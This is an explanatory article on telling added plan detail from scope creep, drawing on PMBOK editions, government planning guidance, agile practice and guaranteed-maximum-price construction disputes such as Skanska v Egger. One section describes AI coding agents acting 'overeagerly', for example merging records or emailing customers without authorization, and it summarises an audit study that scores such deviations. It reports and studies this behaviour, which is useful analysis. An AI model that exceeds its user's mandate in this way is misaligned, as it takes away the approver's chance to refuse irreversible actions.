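# Telling progressive elaboration from scope creep in projects and in AI agents' plans

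## Approved scope, added detail and changed scope

A project is a temporary undertaking to create a particular product, service or result, such as a bridge, a computer system or a move to a new office. Before money and people go into it, a person or body, called the approver, has to consent. The approver usually consents to a short, general plan, called the coarse plan. The team then writes a longer one, called the detailed plan, which sets out step by step how it will carry out the coarse plan.

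Project managers use "progressive elaboration" to mean adding detail to a plan as more information becomes available, and "scope creep" to mean uncontrolled growth in the work itself, without matching changes to time, cost and resources. The two can look alike because in both cases a later document contains steps that the earlier one did not. People in building, government purchasing and engineering routinely have to tell them apart, and people who hand tasks to AI systems now do too.

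### Why approval comes before the detail

At the start of a project, planners can often write only a coarse plan. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) advises agencies to plan near-term work in detail and later work loosely. According to GAO's *Rolling Wave Planning*, the detailed tasks in a schedule typically last four to eight weeks each and fall within six months to a year of the current date. Detailed forecasting is often difficult beyond nine to twelve months, and some schedules include detail for only the next two or three months. Later work is grouped into "planning packages", large blocks that may each represent several months of effort or a whole future contract. Planners break each block into tasks as it gets closer and they understand it better.

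Planning everything in detail on the first day would not solve this problem. GAO warns that more detail does not necessarily bring more accuracy, and that detailing vague, distant work too soon leads to constant revision. A planning package covers work whose steps are not yet known, but it must still trace to an element of the work breakdown structure, the hierarchical list of everything the project has to do.

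Planning also costs money. British officials who want to spend public funds on any scale must first write a business case, which gives decision makers the evidence they need to assess the proposal. HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases for Projects and Programmes* (2026) calls for enough detail to support a sound decision and no more time or resources than that requires, with effort in proportion to scale, cost, complexity and risk. Scottish Government's *The 3 phases of a business case* gives rough lengths of one or two pages for £1,000 and possibly more than fifty for a £1 million project. On those figures, each page covers £500 to £1,000 in the small case and up to £20,000 in the large one. Large projects get longer plans, but each page leaves much more to settle later.

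The same Scottish guidance divides the business case into three phases (Strategic Outline Case, Outline Business Case, Full Business Case), and officials add detail at each. In the first phase, they describe the problem, argue for a change, draw up a long list of options and agree a short list. An approver who supports the project at that point has accepted that the problem is worth solving, along with a short list of ways to solve it. The approver can also stop a weak proposal then, before anyone has paid for a full design.

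### A database move

A small project is enough to fix the vocabulary. Suppose that a company keeps its customer records on an old server, and that an approver there accepts the following coarse plan:

1. Copy the customer database to a new server.
2. Test the copy.
3. Switch the application over on Saturday night.
4. Keep the old database for thirty days.
5. Spend at most $1,000.

The application is the program that staff and customers use to read and change the records. Switching it over means pointing it at the new server.

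Scope covers both what a project will produce and the work needed to produce it. The Project Management Institute's lexicon defines project scope as the work performed to deliver something with specified features and functions (PMI, 2024). Those features and functions are the product scope. Textbooks such as O'Reilly's *Defining and Managing Project and Product Scope* teach the two as separate ideas, and planners may draw them separately. *What is scope management*, from Britain's Association for Project Management (APM), describes one breakdown of the deliverables and another of the work required to produce them. In the database move, the product is the same set of customer records, in the same form, on a new server that the application can use. The work is the copying, testing, switching and keeping. Either can grow without the other. For example, testing the copy five times adds work but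 doesn't change the product.

The baseline is the approved version of a plan, which people may change only by a formal decision and which they use afterwards for comparison. All five lines above belong to it. PMI has separate terms for scope, schedule and cost baselines, so the Saturday and the thirty days would fall under schedule and the $1,000 under cost. ISO's *Project, programme and portfolio management* (2024) defines a baseline only as a reference for monitoring and controlling performance, and doesn't mention approval or formal change. PMI's inclusion of both matters for telling added detail from changed scope, because a comparison with a plan that anyone can edit unnoticed proves very little.

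In change control, someone proposes a change to the baseline, and someone with authority assesses it and accepts or refuses it. If the only engineer who knows the application is away on Saturday, the team can ask to switch over on Sunday instead. If the approver agrees, line 3 is changed and later comparisons use the new text. If the approver refuses, the switchover stays on Saturday and the team must find another engineer.

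Not every small change needs a signature. Stanford University IT advises software teams to agree early on which changes need approval and on what counts as a bug rather than a change. Fixing a fault in the copy delivers what the approver was already promised, while adding a search function goes beyond it.

Scope creep can be defined fairly exactly once a project has a baseline and a change procedure. PMI, whose wording has varied over the years, defines it as uncontrolled expansion of the product or project without adjustments to time, cost and resources. PMI's *Top five causes of scope creep ... and what to do about them* states that an expansion the approver has accepted is not scope creep, however large it is. *Scope Patrol* (Elton, 2018) reports PMI's survey finding for that year that 52 percent of projects completed in the previous twelve months had experienced scope creep or uncontrolled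 changes, up from 43 percent five years before. These percentages depend on what respondents regard as uncontrolled, so they are better evidence of how often people complain of scope creep than of how much of it there is.

Gold plating is a narrower term, for extras that the project team adds on its own initiative. In a typical example from O'Reilly's *CAPM/PMP Project Management Certification All-In-One Exam Guide, 4th Edition*, a project has one year, a tight budget and little room for error, and a team member called Tony decides on his own to build in "extras" that will make the result snappier and easier for the customer to use. His motives are good, which is usual in gold plating and one reason it is hard to police. In other cases of creep, the customer keeps asking for one more small thing.

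### Detail, change and a doubtful case

Once the approver has accepted the five lines, the team has to decide how to carry them out. Three of the steps it might write down serve as examples.

The team's choice of copying tool is clearly added detail. Several programs can copy a database, the coarse plan doesn't specify one, and the team has to pick one to carry out line 1. The approver gets the same result from any of them, provided that the copy is faithful and the bill stays under $1,000.

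Someone on the team might also propose redesigning the customer records during the move, splitting the single address field into street, city and postcode and adding a field for a second telephone number. This would change the scope, even if the records badly need a redesign, because the new database would no longer be a copy of the old one. Programmers would have to alter the application to match, and if the new server failed in the second week, the company could not simply go back to the old database, because its records would have a different structure.

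The team also considers emailing every customer to warn them that the application will be unavailable for part of Saturday night. The email could count as added detail, because any switch-over involves an interruption and a competent team gives notice of one. It could also count as changed scope, because the coarse plan doesn't mention customers, and the email would go to thousands of people outside the company in the company's name and couldn't be taken back. Both arguments are reasonable, and reasonable approvers would also disagree, with some annoyed to find that the email had gone out and others annoyed to find that it hadn't.

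### Authorized, needed and desirable

Arguments about a step like the email tend to mix up three questions: whether the step is within what the approver accepted, whether the project needs it, and whether it is a good idea. Almost any combination of answers is possible, as a few more steps from the database move show.

| Step | Within what the approver accepted? | Needed for the move? | A good idea? |
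|---|---|---|---|
| Test the copy before switching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rent extra storage, bringing the total to $1,300 | No | Yes, if the records will not fit otherwise | Perhaps |
| Merge duplicate customer records | No | No | Probably |
| Switch over on Saturday night, in the middle of the company's biggest sale | Yes | No, another night would do | No |

Each question also needs different evidence. Whether a step is authorized depends on the approval and what the approver understood by it. Whether the project needs the step is a technical question, and the team usually knows more about it than the approver does. Whether the step is a good idea depends on its consequences, including those for people outside the project.

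People most easily misjudge the extra storage. An engineer who discovers that the records will not fit cannot conclude that the approver wants the storage just because the move requires it. The approver wanted the move at a price of up to $1,000, and at $1,300 might prefer to delete old records first, wait for next year's budget or drop the move. Project managers handle such situations with a management reserve, which PMI defines as time or money that management sets aside beyond the baseline and releases for unforeseen work within the scope. Work can therefore be unforeseen and still fall within the scope, but management must release the reserve before the team can use it.

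Merging the duplicates is a useful step taken without permission. The PMI article on the causes of scope creep grants that extra functionality may be desirable, and Villanova University's *Scope Creep Happens* observes that a change of scope sometimes leads to a better outcome. Writers on scope creep still want someone to weigh an addition before the team builds it. Two entries that look like duplicates may be a father and son with the same name at the same address, and the approver may know that when the engineer does not.

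The Saturday switch-over is the reverse. The approver may have chosen the date before the marketing department chose the date of the sale. If the team goes ahead, it keeps strictly to the plan, but the company loses a night's orders. Authorization entitles the team to act but doesn't make the action wise. The sensible course is to tell the approver about the sale and ask for another night. This is again change control, but here the team requesting the change already has permission to act.

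### When an AI agent writes the plan and carries it out

An AI agent is an AI system that can "plan, reason, and use tools" to accomplish real-world tasks, in the words of Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A tool is anything that software can operate, such as a web browser, an email account or a database. Coding agents are agents that write and run computer programs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) names four: Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They work on developers' own machines and have access to the files, the network and the shell, the command line used to control a computer.

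A company could give such an agent the five lines of the coarse plan and the passwords to both servers. The agent might then write the detailed plan and also carry it out. In construction, an architect hands drawings to a contractor, which gives someone an occasion to compare them with what the client approved. With an agent, that occasion exists only if the approver requires the detailed plan before any work begins. Otherwise the agent can choose a copying tool, notice the duplicate records and merge them in one uninterrupted run, and the approver learns of the merge afterwards or not at all.

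An overeager action is one that an agent takes in pursuit of a legitimate task but that exceeds what the user authorized. It is closely related to gold plating, and the same questions need to be kept separate. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has an AI judge read the record of a coding agent's work and give two scores from 1 to 10. The deviation score measures how far the agent's actions went beyond the user's "effective mandate", roughly what a reasonable user would think they had authorized. The consequence score measures how serious the unauthorized actions were, including whether anyone could reverse them. An agent that added a harmless comment to a file outside its task could therefore score higher on deviation than on consequence. The consequence score would not count the Saturday switch-over, whatever it cost in lost orders, because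 the switch-over was authorized.

Reversibility matters more when planning and execution happen at the same time. If the agent has merged the duplicates, the company can still recover the original records from the old database for thirty days. But if it has emailed the customers, an approver who would have refused can no longer stop the emails.

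## How the PMBOK Guide separates elaboration from scope creep

Much of the vocabulary of scope comes from the PMBOK Guide, a reference book that PMI has revised every few years since 1996 and uses as a foundation for its professional certification. (PMBOK stands for "project management body of knowledge".) The PMBOK Guide has long distinguished progressive elaboration from scope creep, but the way it distinguishes them has changed between editions.

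### From constant scope to controlled scope

According to the Project Management Institute's *A Guide to the Project Management Body of Knowledge* (1996), projects involve progressive elaboration because each one makes something new, whose characteristics nobody can describe fully in advance. But if the scope is properly defined, the work to be done "should remain constant even as the product characteristics are progressively elaborated".

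Read strictly, this sentence means that a team is elaborating only if the description of the product gets longer while the work stays the same. But a team whose work has grown can always answer that nobody defined the scope properly. One of the guide's own examples has this weakness. A drug research project starts out as "clinical trials of XYZ" because nobody knows yet how many trials it will take or how large they will be. Later the description becomes three Phase I, four Phase II and two Phase III trials, and the team then decides how many patients in the Phase I trials get which doses. The scope has stayed constant only because "clinical trials of XYZ" describes any number of trials. A sponsor who had set aside money for four would consider nine an increase in scope.

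By the third edition of *A Guide to the Project Management Body of Knowledge* (2004), the Project Management Institute (PMI) had changed the sentence so that the scope "should be controlled" while the team elaborates the specifications. The change looks deliberate, because PMI kept most of the surrounding passage, including the advice to coordinate elaboration with scope definition, particularly for work under contract. In the 1996 edition, the team elaborated the product. In the 2004 edition, the project scope itself starts out broad and becomes more explicit as the team learns more, so it can hardly stay constant.

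The new wording allows the work to change while the team fills in the plan. The Project Management Institute's chapter *Project Scope Management* (1996) already allowed the scope statement to be revised during the project. But an outsider could check whether scope had stayed "constant" by comparing two documents, whereas checking whether a change was "controlled" requires knowing who proposed it, who examined its effects and who agreed to it.

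Another edit had a similar effect. In 1996, planners had to describe in advance how they would identify and classify scope changes. The Project Management Institute called this particularly difficult, and therefore essential, while the product's characteristics were still taking shape. The matching list in 2004 includes how the team will process change requests, which are made only after someone has decided that something is a change, but not how the team will recognize a change.

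The 2004 edition also replaced the drug trials example with an economic development project. The project's product is first defined as improving the quality of life of a community's poorest residents, and then as giving 500 of them access to food and water. The next round might focus entirely on growing and marketing crops, with water as a secondary priority for later. The Project Management Institute presents the whole sequence as progressive elaboration. But the last step postpones the water as well as adding detail about the farming, and a donor who gave money for food and water could fairly complain that the plan had changed.

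Another difficulty is that the baseline used to judge changes can itself contain scope creep. In the 2004 edition, the scope baseline consists of the approved detailed scope statement, the work breakdown structure and a dictionary describing the elements of that structure. All three are results of elaboration. If the team in the database move writes the new address fields into page 14 of its detailed plan, and the approver signs the plan without noticing, the fields become part of the baseline and change control will protect them. The guide tells teams to send changes that come up during detailing through change control, but someone on the team has to recognize that they are changes.

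### Creep as a failure of procedure

The glossary of the 2004 edition defines scope creep as adding features and functionality without addressing the effects on time, costs and resources, or without the customer's approval. The 2008 edition uses the same words. By 2012, PMI's lexicon had the present wording about "uncontrolled expansion", which Orlando (2013) quotes in *Scope and stakeholder management* and PMI still used in 2024. The newer definition no longer mentions the customer's approval, though "uncontrolled" presumably covers it.

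The two definitions describe the addition only as a feature, a function or an expansion, and progressive elaboration can add features too. In the 2024 lexicon, a team that takes an "iterative approach" begins with a simplified version of the product and then "progressively elaborates, adding to the feature set" until the product is complete. A new feature can therefore be elaboration or creep, depending on how people handled it.

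Richard and Elizabeth Larson's case study, in the paper on the causes of scope creep that PMI published in 2009, shows how this works out. New Energy, a supplier of wind turbines and solar equipment, buys a software package to calculate its sales staff's commissions. Don, the head of accounting, approves the plan, and Mary manages the project with a single systems analyst, Bob. The project then grows in three ways:

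- Chris, the vice president of sales, asks for a copy of the most common sales screen as a web page, and Bob agrees because it is easy.
- The sales department announces a product line with an entirely different commission structure, and Don tells the team to include it without moving the deadline.
- Bill, a developer who is ahead of schedule, offers to connect the package to the general ledger, the company's central accounting record, and Mary agrees.

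The Larsons' working definition of scope creep is work that nobody has authorized. The glossary definition, which they quote, also counts additions whose effects on time and cost nobody has addressed, so even an authorized addition can be creep under it.

| Addition | Who agreed | Creep under the 2004 and 2008 glossary? | Creep if only unauthorized work counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page for sales staff | Bob, the analyst | Yes | Yes |
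| New commission structure | Don, the approver | Probably, since the deadline stayed put | No |
| Link to the general ledger | Mary, the project manager | Yes | Yes, unless Mary had authority to approve it |

The Larsons are right to still list the new commission structure among the project's pitfalls. Linking to the ledger took longer than Bill had expected, he did not finish testing the exceptions in the commission system, and the package went live on schedule with faults. Don's order was properly authorized, but it had left the team no slack to absorb the delay and finish testing.

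The last two columns depend on who agreed to the change and what happened to the deadline, and very little on what the software does. If Don had signed off on the web page and given the team another week, the same page would have been a legitimate change.

Orlando retells a colleague's consulting story that shows the same thing on a larger scale. A client's minor projects, each with a budget under $50,000, were supposed to take 80 to 100 days but took 260 on average. The client's managers listed 185 projects as late, although neither the project managers nor the end users considered them late. The colleague's team spent a week investigating and found that on most of them the requirements had changed but the agreed end date had not. If someone had moved the dates when the requirements changed, the same work finishing on the same day would have been on time, and the additions would have been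 managed changes under PMI's definition instead of creep.

These definitions show a manager how to handle a known change by working out its effects, adjusting the budget and dates, and getting a signature. They are much less help in deciding whether a line in a detailed plan is a change at all. They also don't fix how strict the procedure has to be. The 2004 edition allows the plan for managing scope to be informal and broadly framed where that suits the project, and the Project Management Institute's *PMBOK® Guide* page describes the process guidance in the eighth edition (November 2025) as "non-prescriptive". So an engineer's small addition could be creep in a company that wants a form for everything and ordinary work in one that gives engineers discretion. Strict procedures also have drawbacks. The Larsons warn that a cumbersome one can lead project managers to reject changes that would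 have benefited the project, which they call "scope kill", and can tempt people to bypass it.

### What the survey figures measure

PMI's survey figure of 52 percent for 2018 is for a category that Elton reports as "scope creep or uncontrolled changes to the project's scope". To apply that definition to a project, a respondent has to know whether the right person approved each addition and whether anyone adjusted the budget and schedule to match. Don and Bob might well have given different answers about the New Energy project.

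The figure can also change when projects grow as much as before. A company will report less creep if it starts recording every addition as an approved change, and more if it tightens its rules but nobody follows them. The rise from 43 percent five years earlier could reflect more unapproved growth, worse paperwork or a lower tolerance for either.

Survey respondents may not have PMI's definition in mind. In the blog post *Inside Project Management*, the consultancy Kepner-Tregoe complains that people apply the term to many kinds of anomalies that force a change of plan or budget, and sometimes blame creep for an overrun as though that absolved the project manager. Even writers for PMI use the term loosely. Sliger (2010), in *Goodbye, scope creep--hello, agile!*, includes additions that come with extra time and funding, which PMI's definition excludes. The article that reports the 52 percent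 has a sidebar on the upside of scope creep, which describes a project at the hospital group MedStar Health. The team was installing a server for sleep-study data at one hospital when a second hospital asked to join. The team got permission from its executive sponsors, relaunched the project with larger servers, and accepted higher costs and nearly ten more months. This was not scope creep by PMI's definition, but it appeared as an example in a magazine published by PMI, so some survey respondents probably counted similar projects too.

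The survey is weak evidence of how often a detailed plan includes work outside the approved plan, because respondents could answer it without comparing any plans.

### Does the detail add up to the approved work?

The guide does contain one test of content, which has lasted better than the sentence about constant scope. Scope management is supposed to ensure that a project includes all the work required "and only the work required". The phrase appears in 1996, in 2004 and again in 2008, in the chapter opening that GlobalSpec's *A Guide to the Project Management Body Of Knowledge* reproduces. Under this test, when planners split an item into smaller ones, the smaller ones must be necessary and sufficient to complete it, so planners add anything missing and remove anything superfluous. LibreTexts' *Glossary* calls a version of this the "100% rule", which says the work breakdown structure must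 include all the project work and nothing outside the authorized scope.

A team can apply the test by striking out a detailed item and checking whether the approved item above it would still be complete. In the database move, the copy of the records would still be faithful without the new address fields, so those fields are surplus. Without testing of the copy, line 2 of the coarse plan would be incomplete, so the testing belongs in the detailed plan.

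The test works only if "necessary" is read loosely. Read literally, it would rule out every copying program in turn, because another would always do. The plan does need some program that does the job. The email to customers is harder to judge, because it is necessary only if "switch the application over" includes giving notice. It is some progress to be arguing about the meaning of line 3 instead of the email, but the approver may never have thought about what line 3 meant.

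The PMBOK Guide has dealt with unmentioned items in two ways. The 1996 edition treated any deliverable not explicitly included as excluded. Under the 2004 edition, the scope statement was to explicitly exclude anything a stakeholder might otherwise assume was included. The 1996 rule gives an answer in every case, but sometimes a silly one, such as a switch-over with no warning to customers because nobody had listed a warning. The 2004 rule requires the planner to foresee what other people will assume, and a planner who could do that reliably would have few scope disputes anyway.

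A change can also pass the test without being permitted. The extra storage for the database move can pass and still exceed the $1,000 limit, so limits like that need a different check.

### Does each estimate stay inside the last one?

GoSkills' *Progressive Elaboration*, an online lesson built around the guide, allows a team to refine a numerical requirement as long as each new figure stays within the bounds set at the previous step. The lesson's example is reliability, measured in hours of use. The previous product managed 2,000 hours and the target is 5,000, but the team does not yet know whether the technology can reach it. If the approver accepts a range of 2,000 to 5,000 hours, the team might narrow it to 3,500 to 4,500 after some design work and settle on 4,200 after testing.

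Each later range must lie inside the one before it, starting from the approved range. Here the width shrinks from 3,000 hours to 1,000 and then to a single figure. If the team now proposes 5,500 hours, that is outside everything the approver has accepted, so someone with authority has to decide. A longer-lasting product may sound like good news, but it still needs that decision because it might require more expensive parts or months of further testing that the approver would rather not pay for.

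This rule is better than the more natural one of allowing small changes, because nested ranges cannot drift outside the original range. If a team may raise the target by up to 10 percent at each revision, three revisions can take it from 5,000 to 6,655, a third higher than the approver agreed to.

Whether a figure outside the latest range counts as a change depends on who narrowed the range. Suppose the team settles on 3,500 to 4,500, then finds it could reach 4,800, which is still inside the approved range. If the engineers narrowed the range for their own planning, the approver has already accepted 4,800 and need not be asked again. If the approver agreed to the narrower range and other people have since relied on it, moving outside it is a change. The lesson compares each figure with the previous step, which is cautious and gives the right answer if the approver signs each narrowing.

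Estimates of time and cost fit the rule less well than design targets do. The 2004 edition gives two examples of how to write an estimate: "2 weeks ± 2 days", meaning eight to twelve working days, and a 15 percent probability that a task will take more than three weeks. A task with the second estimate could take four weeks without anyone adding work to it. An estimate outside the range is a reason to ask for a decision about money or time, but weak evidence that the content of the work has changed.

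The opposite error is more serious, because a plan can change a great deal while every figure stays in range. Elton reports that a team installing hardware at NXP Semiconductors found its plan had left out several company locations that also needed the equipment. The manager nearly doubled the scope, but a good relationship with the supplier prevented any significant effect on cost or time. A reviewer who looked only at the budget and schedule would have seen almost no sign of the change.

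The company wanted the addition in that case, but an unwanted addition can also stay within the plan's ranges. Suppose the new server in the database move comes with a free analytics service, and an engineer switches it on, so that a copy of the customer records goes to an outside firm every night. The bill stays under $1,000, the switch-over happens on Saturday and the old database stays for thirty days. No range in the plan covers sharing customer data, because nobody thought to set one. The necessity test catches this addition, since the move is complete without it, but passes the extra storage, which the range test catches. A reviewer needs both tests, and would still have to make up their own mind about the email.

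### The agile objection

All of this assumes that an approved list of features is worth defending, which many software developers doubt. Teams that use agile methods deliver a product in small pieces and expect the requirements to change along the way. Sliger argues that fixing a feature list at the start assumes perfect knowledge of what users will want, what competitors will do and what the technology will allow. She says that this was tolerable when a team could finish a product before its customers changed their minds, but that business now moves too fast for it to work.

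Agile teams therefore fix the time and resources and let the features vary, reversing the usual practice of fixing the features and estimating the time and money. In Scrum, an agile method, the customer or a representative keeps a ranked list of features called the backlog. The team takes the top items, works out their details and builds them in a short period called a sprint. Nobody may change those items during the sprint, but the customer can reorder the list at will between sprints. Sliger writes that scope creep does not occur under this arrangement, because everyone expects the scope to change.

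PMI now accommodates this view. Its lexicon defines backlog refinement as progressively elaborating the backlog's content and reprioritizing it, so the term covers both adding detail and changing the order of the work.

Claudia Farias, a program director at the Mexican bank Citibanamex, told Elton that people commonly and wrongly conclude that changes on agile projects need no control. The budget is usually limited, so nobody should add a requirement to the backlog without checking its effect on the budget, and a team can often trade one requirement for another of similar size. Sliger's own description also includes more control than her title suggests. Somebody owns the backlog, and the team may not take on new work mid-sprint. Instead of having a feature list approved, agile teams have an order of priority approved, and someone still needs the authority to approve it.

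The person who reorders the backlog may not be the person who approved the project. Suppose a finance director agrees to spend $200,000 over twenty weeks on a backlog of thirty features, and the team builds three in each two-week sprint. After four sprints, it has finished twelve. The sales manager, who manages the backlog, then puts six new features at the top. The team has time for only eighteen more, so the six lowest-ranked original features drop out. The project ends on time and on budget, but without a fifth of the original features. If one of those was the audit log, and the director approved the project mainly to get it, the director has not received what the money was for, even though the method allowed the sales manager to make the change. To prevent this, the director has to say at the start that the audit log must stay in.

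## Design development under a guaranteed maximum price

Building owners often approve a budget before anyone has settled the details, and some ask the builder to guarantee it. The owner hires an architect to design the building and, before the drawings are finished, brings in a builder to advise on cost and materials. The builder then offers a guaranteed maximum price. If the owner accepts, they pay the actual cost of the work plus a fee, up to that maximum, and the builder pays anything above it.

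The unfinished drawings are the coarse plan, and the owner approves them together with the price. The architect keeps drawing, and every later sheet shows things that the earlier ones did not, which raises the question of who pays for them. In Massachusetts, public bodies may agree the price when the design documents are only 60 percent complete, as Gants (2015) explained for the state's highest court in *Coghlin Electrical Contractors, Inc. vs. Gilbane Building Company*. The project in that case, a state psychiatric facility, had a maximum price of $237 million, according to Rubinstein and McBrady (2014) in *Superior Court holds construction manager at-risk responsible for design errors*.

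### What the price includes

*A133* (2019) is the American Institute of Architects' standard contract template for projects with a guaranteed maximum price. Under section 3.2.2, the maximum price includes the cost of further development that is "consistent with the Contract Documents and reasonably inferable therefrom". The contract documents include the drawings and the specifications, which describe materials and workmanship in words. Further development does not include "changes in scope, systems, kinds and quality of materials, finishes, or equipment". Those changes require a change order, a formal amendment that can raise the maximum.

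The price covers an item only if it is consistent with the drawings and a builder would infer it from them. A fountain is consistent with a drawing of an empty lobby, but no builder would infer one. A second lift is inconsistent with drawings that clearly show one, even if a builder might guess that the owner of a six-storey building will eventually want another.

"Reasonably inferable" is a looser standard than "necessary", the word in the PMBOK Guide's test. It depends on what a competent builder would have expected after reading the drawings, even if the owner and builder never discussed the item. The standard works best in a trade with established practices. Builders largely agree on what comes with a door, but database administrators may not agree on whether a switch-over includes emailing customers.

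The list of exclusions has become slightly narrower. In AIA's *A195 Exhibit A* (2008), the words "such things as" came before the list, so a builder could argue that a similar but unlisted item was also a change. A City of South Bend contract with the 2019 wording omits those words. A builder now has to show that a disputed item falls under one of the listed terms, although "scope" is broad enough to cover most disputed items.

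The form also requires the builder to set aside a contingency, a sum that only the builder may use, for costs that belong within the maximum price but have no separate line. The builder can use it to cover a small item that the drawings implied but nobody priced.

### Hinges, stone and a larger cooling plant

Suppose an owner accepts a maximum price of $10 million for a small research building. The drawings at that point show thirty doors but no hinges, a lobby with painted walls, and a room labelled "laboratory" with a cooling plant. The architect's final drawings add the hinges, replace the paint with stone, and show a larger cooling plant, because the owner has explained that the laboratory will hold forty freezers, which give off heat.

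The price includes the door's hinges, since any builder would have expected to supply them. *Managing a Guaranteed Maximum Price While the Drawings Are Still Moving*, a blog post by the architecture firm EVstudio, gives the similar example of an outside wall that later gains flashings (strips that keep water out) and attachments. These may simply be needed to build the wall the builder has already priced. If the final drawings also gave every door an electronic lock connected to a central computer, the builder could fairly call that a new system.

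The stone needs a change order because it changes the kind of finish, and the contract form names finishes. The owner can't present it as more detail about the same wall. The case would be harder if the early drawings had left the finish blank. The builder would then have to show that paint was the reasonable assumption, perhaps because every other wall had it, and the owner might point to an expensive-looking lobby in the architect's sketches.

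The clause doesn't settle who pays for the cooling plant. The owner can argue that the room was always a laboratory, that laboratories often contain equipment that runs hot, and that the new plant is the same kind of machine, only larger. The exclusions cover the kind and quality of equipment but not its size. The builder can answer that the drawings showed a particular plant, that nobody had mentioned forty freezers, and that cooling them is a bigger job and therefore a change in scope.

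Much would depend on whether the early drawings stated the plant's capacity. ConstructionRisk's *Spearin Doctrine Applied to Design Build Contract* (2026) describes a 2025 U.S. federal appeals court ruling on a drawing that required the builder, Balfour Beatty, to match the existing building's 18-inch-thick foundations. The government had described its early design documents as conceptual, but the court held that this requirement was definite enough to count as a design specification, so the government had implicitly warranted the thickness. The contract was of a different kind, but the reasoning would help a builder who had priced a stated cooling capacity, even if everyone knew the drawing was preliminary.

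How much the builder knew would also matter. In the Massachusetts case, an electrical subcontractor alleged, among other things, that the design left two feet above the ceilings for equipment that needed about five. The court held that a builder who had advised on a design could recover the cost of its defects only by showing that it had reasonably relied on the drawings, and that this would be harder to show the more design responsibility the builder had taken on. The ruling concerned defective drawings rather than unfinished ones, but a builder who had attended months of meetings about the laboratory would struggle to argue that it hadn't expected the freezers.

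### A dispute over a chipboard factory

An English judge had to distinguish design development from added scope dozens of times in one case. In April 1997, Skanska agreed to design and build a chipboard factory for Egger at a guaranteed maximum price of £12 million, and Egger was to supply and install the production machinery, as Building magazine reported. Skanska valued its final account at £24.5 million, while Egger valued it at £13 million before deductions, according to Gibson in *Case law 2004–2005*.

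The contract in *Skanska Construction UK Ltd v Egger (Barony) Ltd* (Wilcox, 2004) used its own wording rather than the AIA's. The price covered further details that Egger sent after signing about what it had already asked for. Egger's engineering expert, Walsh, believed that this clause also let Egger give new instructions without paying more. Judge Wilcox rejected that reading and compared the later drawings with Egger's requirements as they stood on 17 April 1997, supplemented by details due that May.

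Wilcox adopted a test from Skanska's expert, Professor Masterton, to separate detail from change. Engineers first produce general drawings, which show the layout and main dimensions, and then detailed ones. Under the test, detail refines the general drawings without changing or expanding anything on them. For example, steel reinforcement has to fit inside concrete of the size shown on the general drawing, and door fittings have to suit the door.

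The test is less helpful when the general drawings show nothing that the later detail could fit inside. Egger's later drawings included concrete plinths under some of the machines. Egger argued that anyone who knew heavy machinery was coming would infer plinths to support it, and Walsh pointed to vertical lines on an early drawing that suggested them. Masterton replied that the lines could just as well be part of a machine, that they gave no dimensions, and that the drawing did not make clear whether the builder or the machine supplier would provide any plinths. Wilcox agreed with Masterton, ruled that the plinths were changes and valued them at £4,110. Skanska did not have to provide them within the agreed price, even though the factory may well have needed something under those machines.

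The same reasoning settled a dispute over the pit for a hammermill, a machine that breaks up wood. Skanska had priced three separate pits and built a single one 17.6 metres long. Walsh read a rectangle on an early drawing as one continuous pit. But the drawing had been marked up to deal with fire escapes, the rectangle ran outside the building, and its lines could equally have represented a plinth. Wilcox remarked that Walsh had the benefit of hindsight, which Skanska's designers lacked when they set the price. For another pit, Egger relied on a plan of one of its other factories, and Wilcox accepted Masterton's evidence that "one would have required a crystal ball" to infer the pit from what Skanska had received.

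Size was a poor guide to whether a difference counted as a change. Wilcox treated the new version of one pit with a moving floor as a change worth £24,980 because it was more complicated to build, even though it had about half the original volume. He also rejected the argument that a much larger foundation was mere detail because the early drawings had shown a foundation of some sort, writing that a request for a garden shed with a lathe in it does not cover a half-acre factory.

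Skanska lost some of its claims. One was for the base of a chimney, to which Egger objected that a chimney could not stand on bare ground. Wilcox rejected the claim as unproven, noting that neither expert had dealt with it in his original report. Keating Chambers' *Skanska Construction UK Limited v Egger (Barony) Limited* records that the Court of Appeal, in another part of the litigation, held that some additional steelwork was already within the contract. In the warehouse, Egger's later drawings added two plinths and enlarged two others. Both experts accepted that these were additional to the original drawings, and Masterton argued that Skanska could not have foreseen them. Wilcox nevertheless agreed with Walsh that they were "pure detail" and gave no further reason. It is hard to see why these plinths were treated differently from those in the production hall, which counted as changes.

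The rulings came in July 2004, more than seven years after the contract. Hundreds of questions about money were still open when the trial began, and the lawyers settled most of those worth less than £1,000.

### Who gains from each label

A change order raises the maximum price, and a detail doesn't. Suppose that the larger cooling plant adds $300,000 to the cost of the research building. The effect of the label depends on where the final cost ends up:

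| Final cost, including the builder's fee | If the plant is a detail (maximum $10 million) | If the plant is a change (maximum $10.3 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $10.2 million | Owner pays $10 million and builder bears $200,000 | Owner pays $10.2 million and builder bears nothing |
| $9.8 million, no bonus for savings | Owner pays $9.8 million | Owner pays $9.8 million |
| $9.8 million, builder gets half the savings as a bonus | Builder's bonus is $100,000 | Builder's bonus is $250,000 |

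The AIA form has blanks for a savings bonus and for adjusting the builder's fee when the work changes, so a change order may be worth more to the builder than the table shows. The plant is the same machine in every row, but the reasons for calling it a detail or a change differ. If the project finishes well below the maximum and there is no bonus, neither side has much reason to care which it is called. Otherwise, the owner has a reason to call it a detail and the builder has a reason to call it a change, because the owner pays the builder for changes.

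An owner and a builder can honestly disagree about what the agreed price covers. The owner remembers always wanting a working laboratory, the builder remembers the plant on the drawing, and both memories may be accurate. But some people deliberately exploit the difference between what the owner intended and what the drawings show. Webster (1994), in *Scope management*, describes contractors who bid low and expect to make up the difference on changes, and clients who leave small details out of the contract in the hope of getting them without a change order.

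When a later drawing makes the work cheaper, the incentives reverse, because a change now earns the owner a credit. At the chipboard factory, Egger replaced a complicated circular foundation for a tower with a simpler square one. Walsh called this design development, which would have left the saving with Skanska. Masterton, though Skanska's expert, insisted that it was a change and that Egger should get the benefit, and Wilcox credited Egger with £10,801. Masterton applied his test even though it cost his own client money, which counts in the test's favour. On some boiler room plinths, Skanska argued that Egger should have a £10,000 saving, and Egger resisted. Presumably neither side wanted to win a small item with an argument that would lose it larger ones. The label a party chooses may therefore reflect its position across the whole account rather than on the single item.

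### Recording what the price was based on

Many of these arguments start with uncertainty about the baseline. The law firm Kegler Brown's *Establishment of the GMP* (2018) blames owners and builders who are careless about recording which set of drawings the price refers to. Unless that set is identified, nobody can determine what was reasonably inferable from it.

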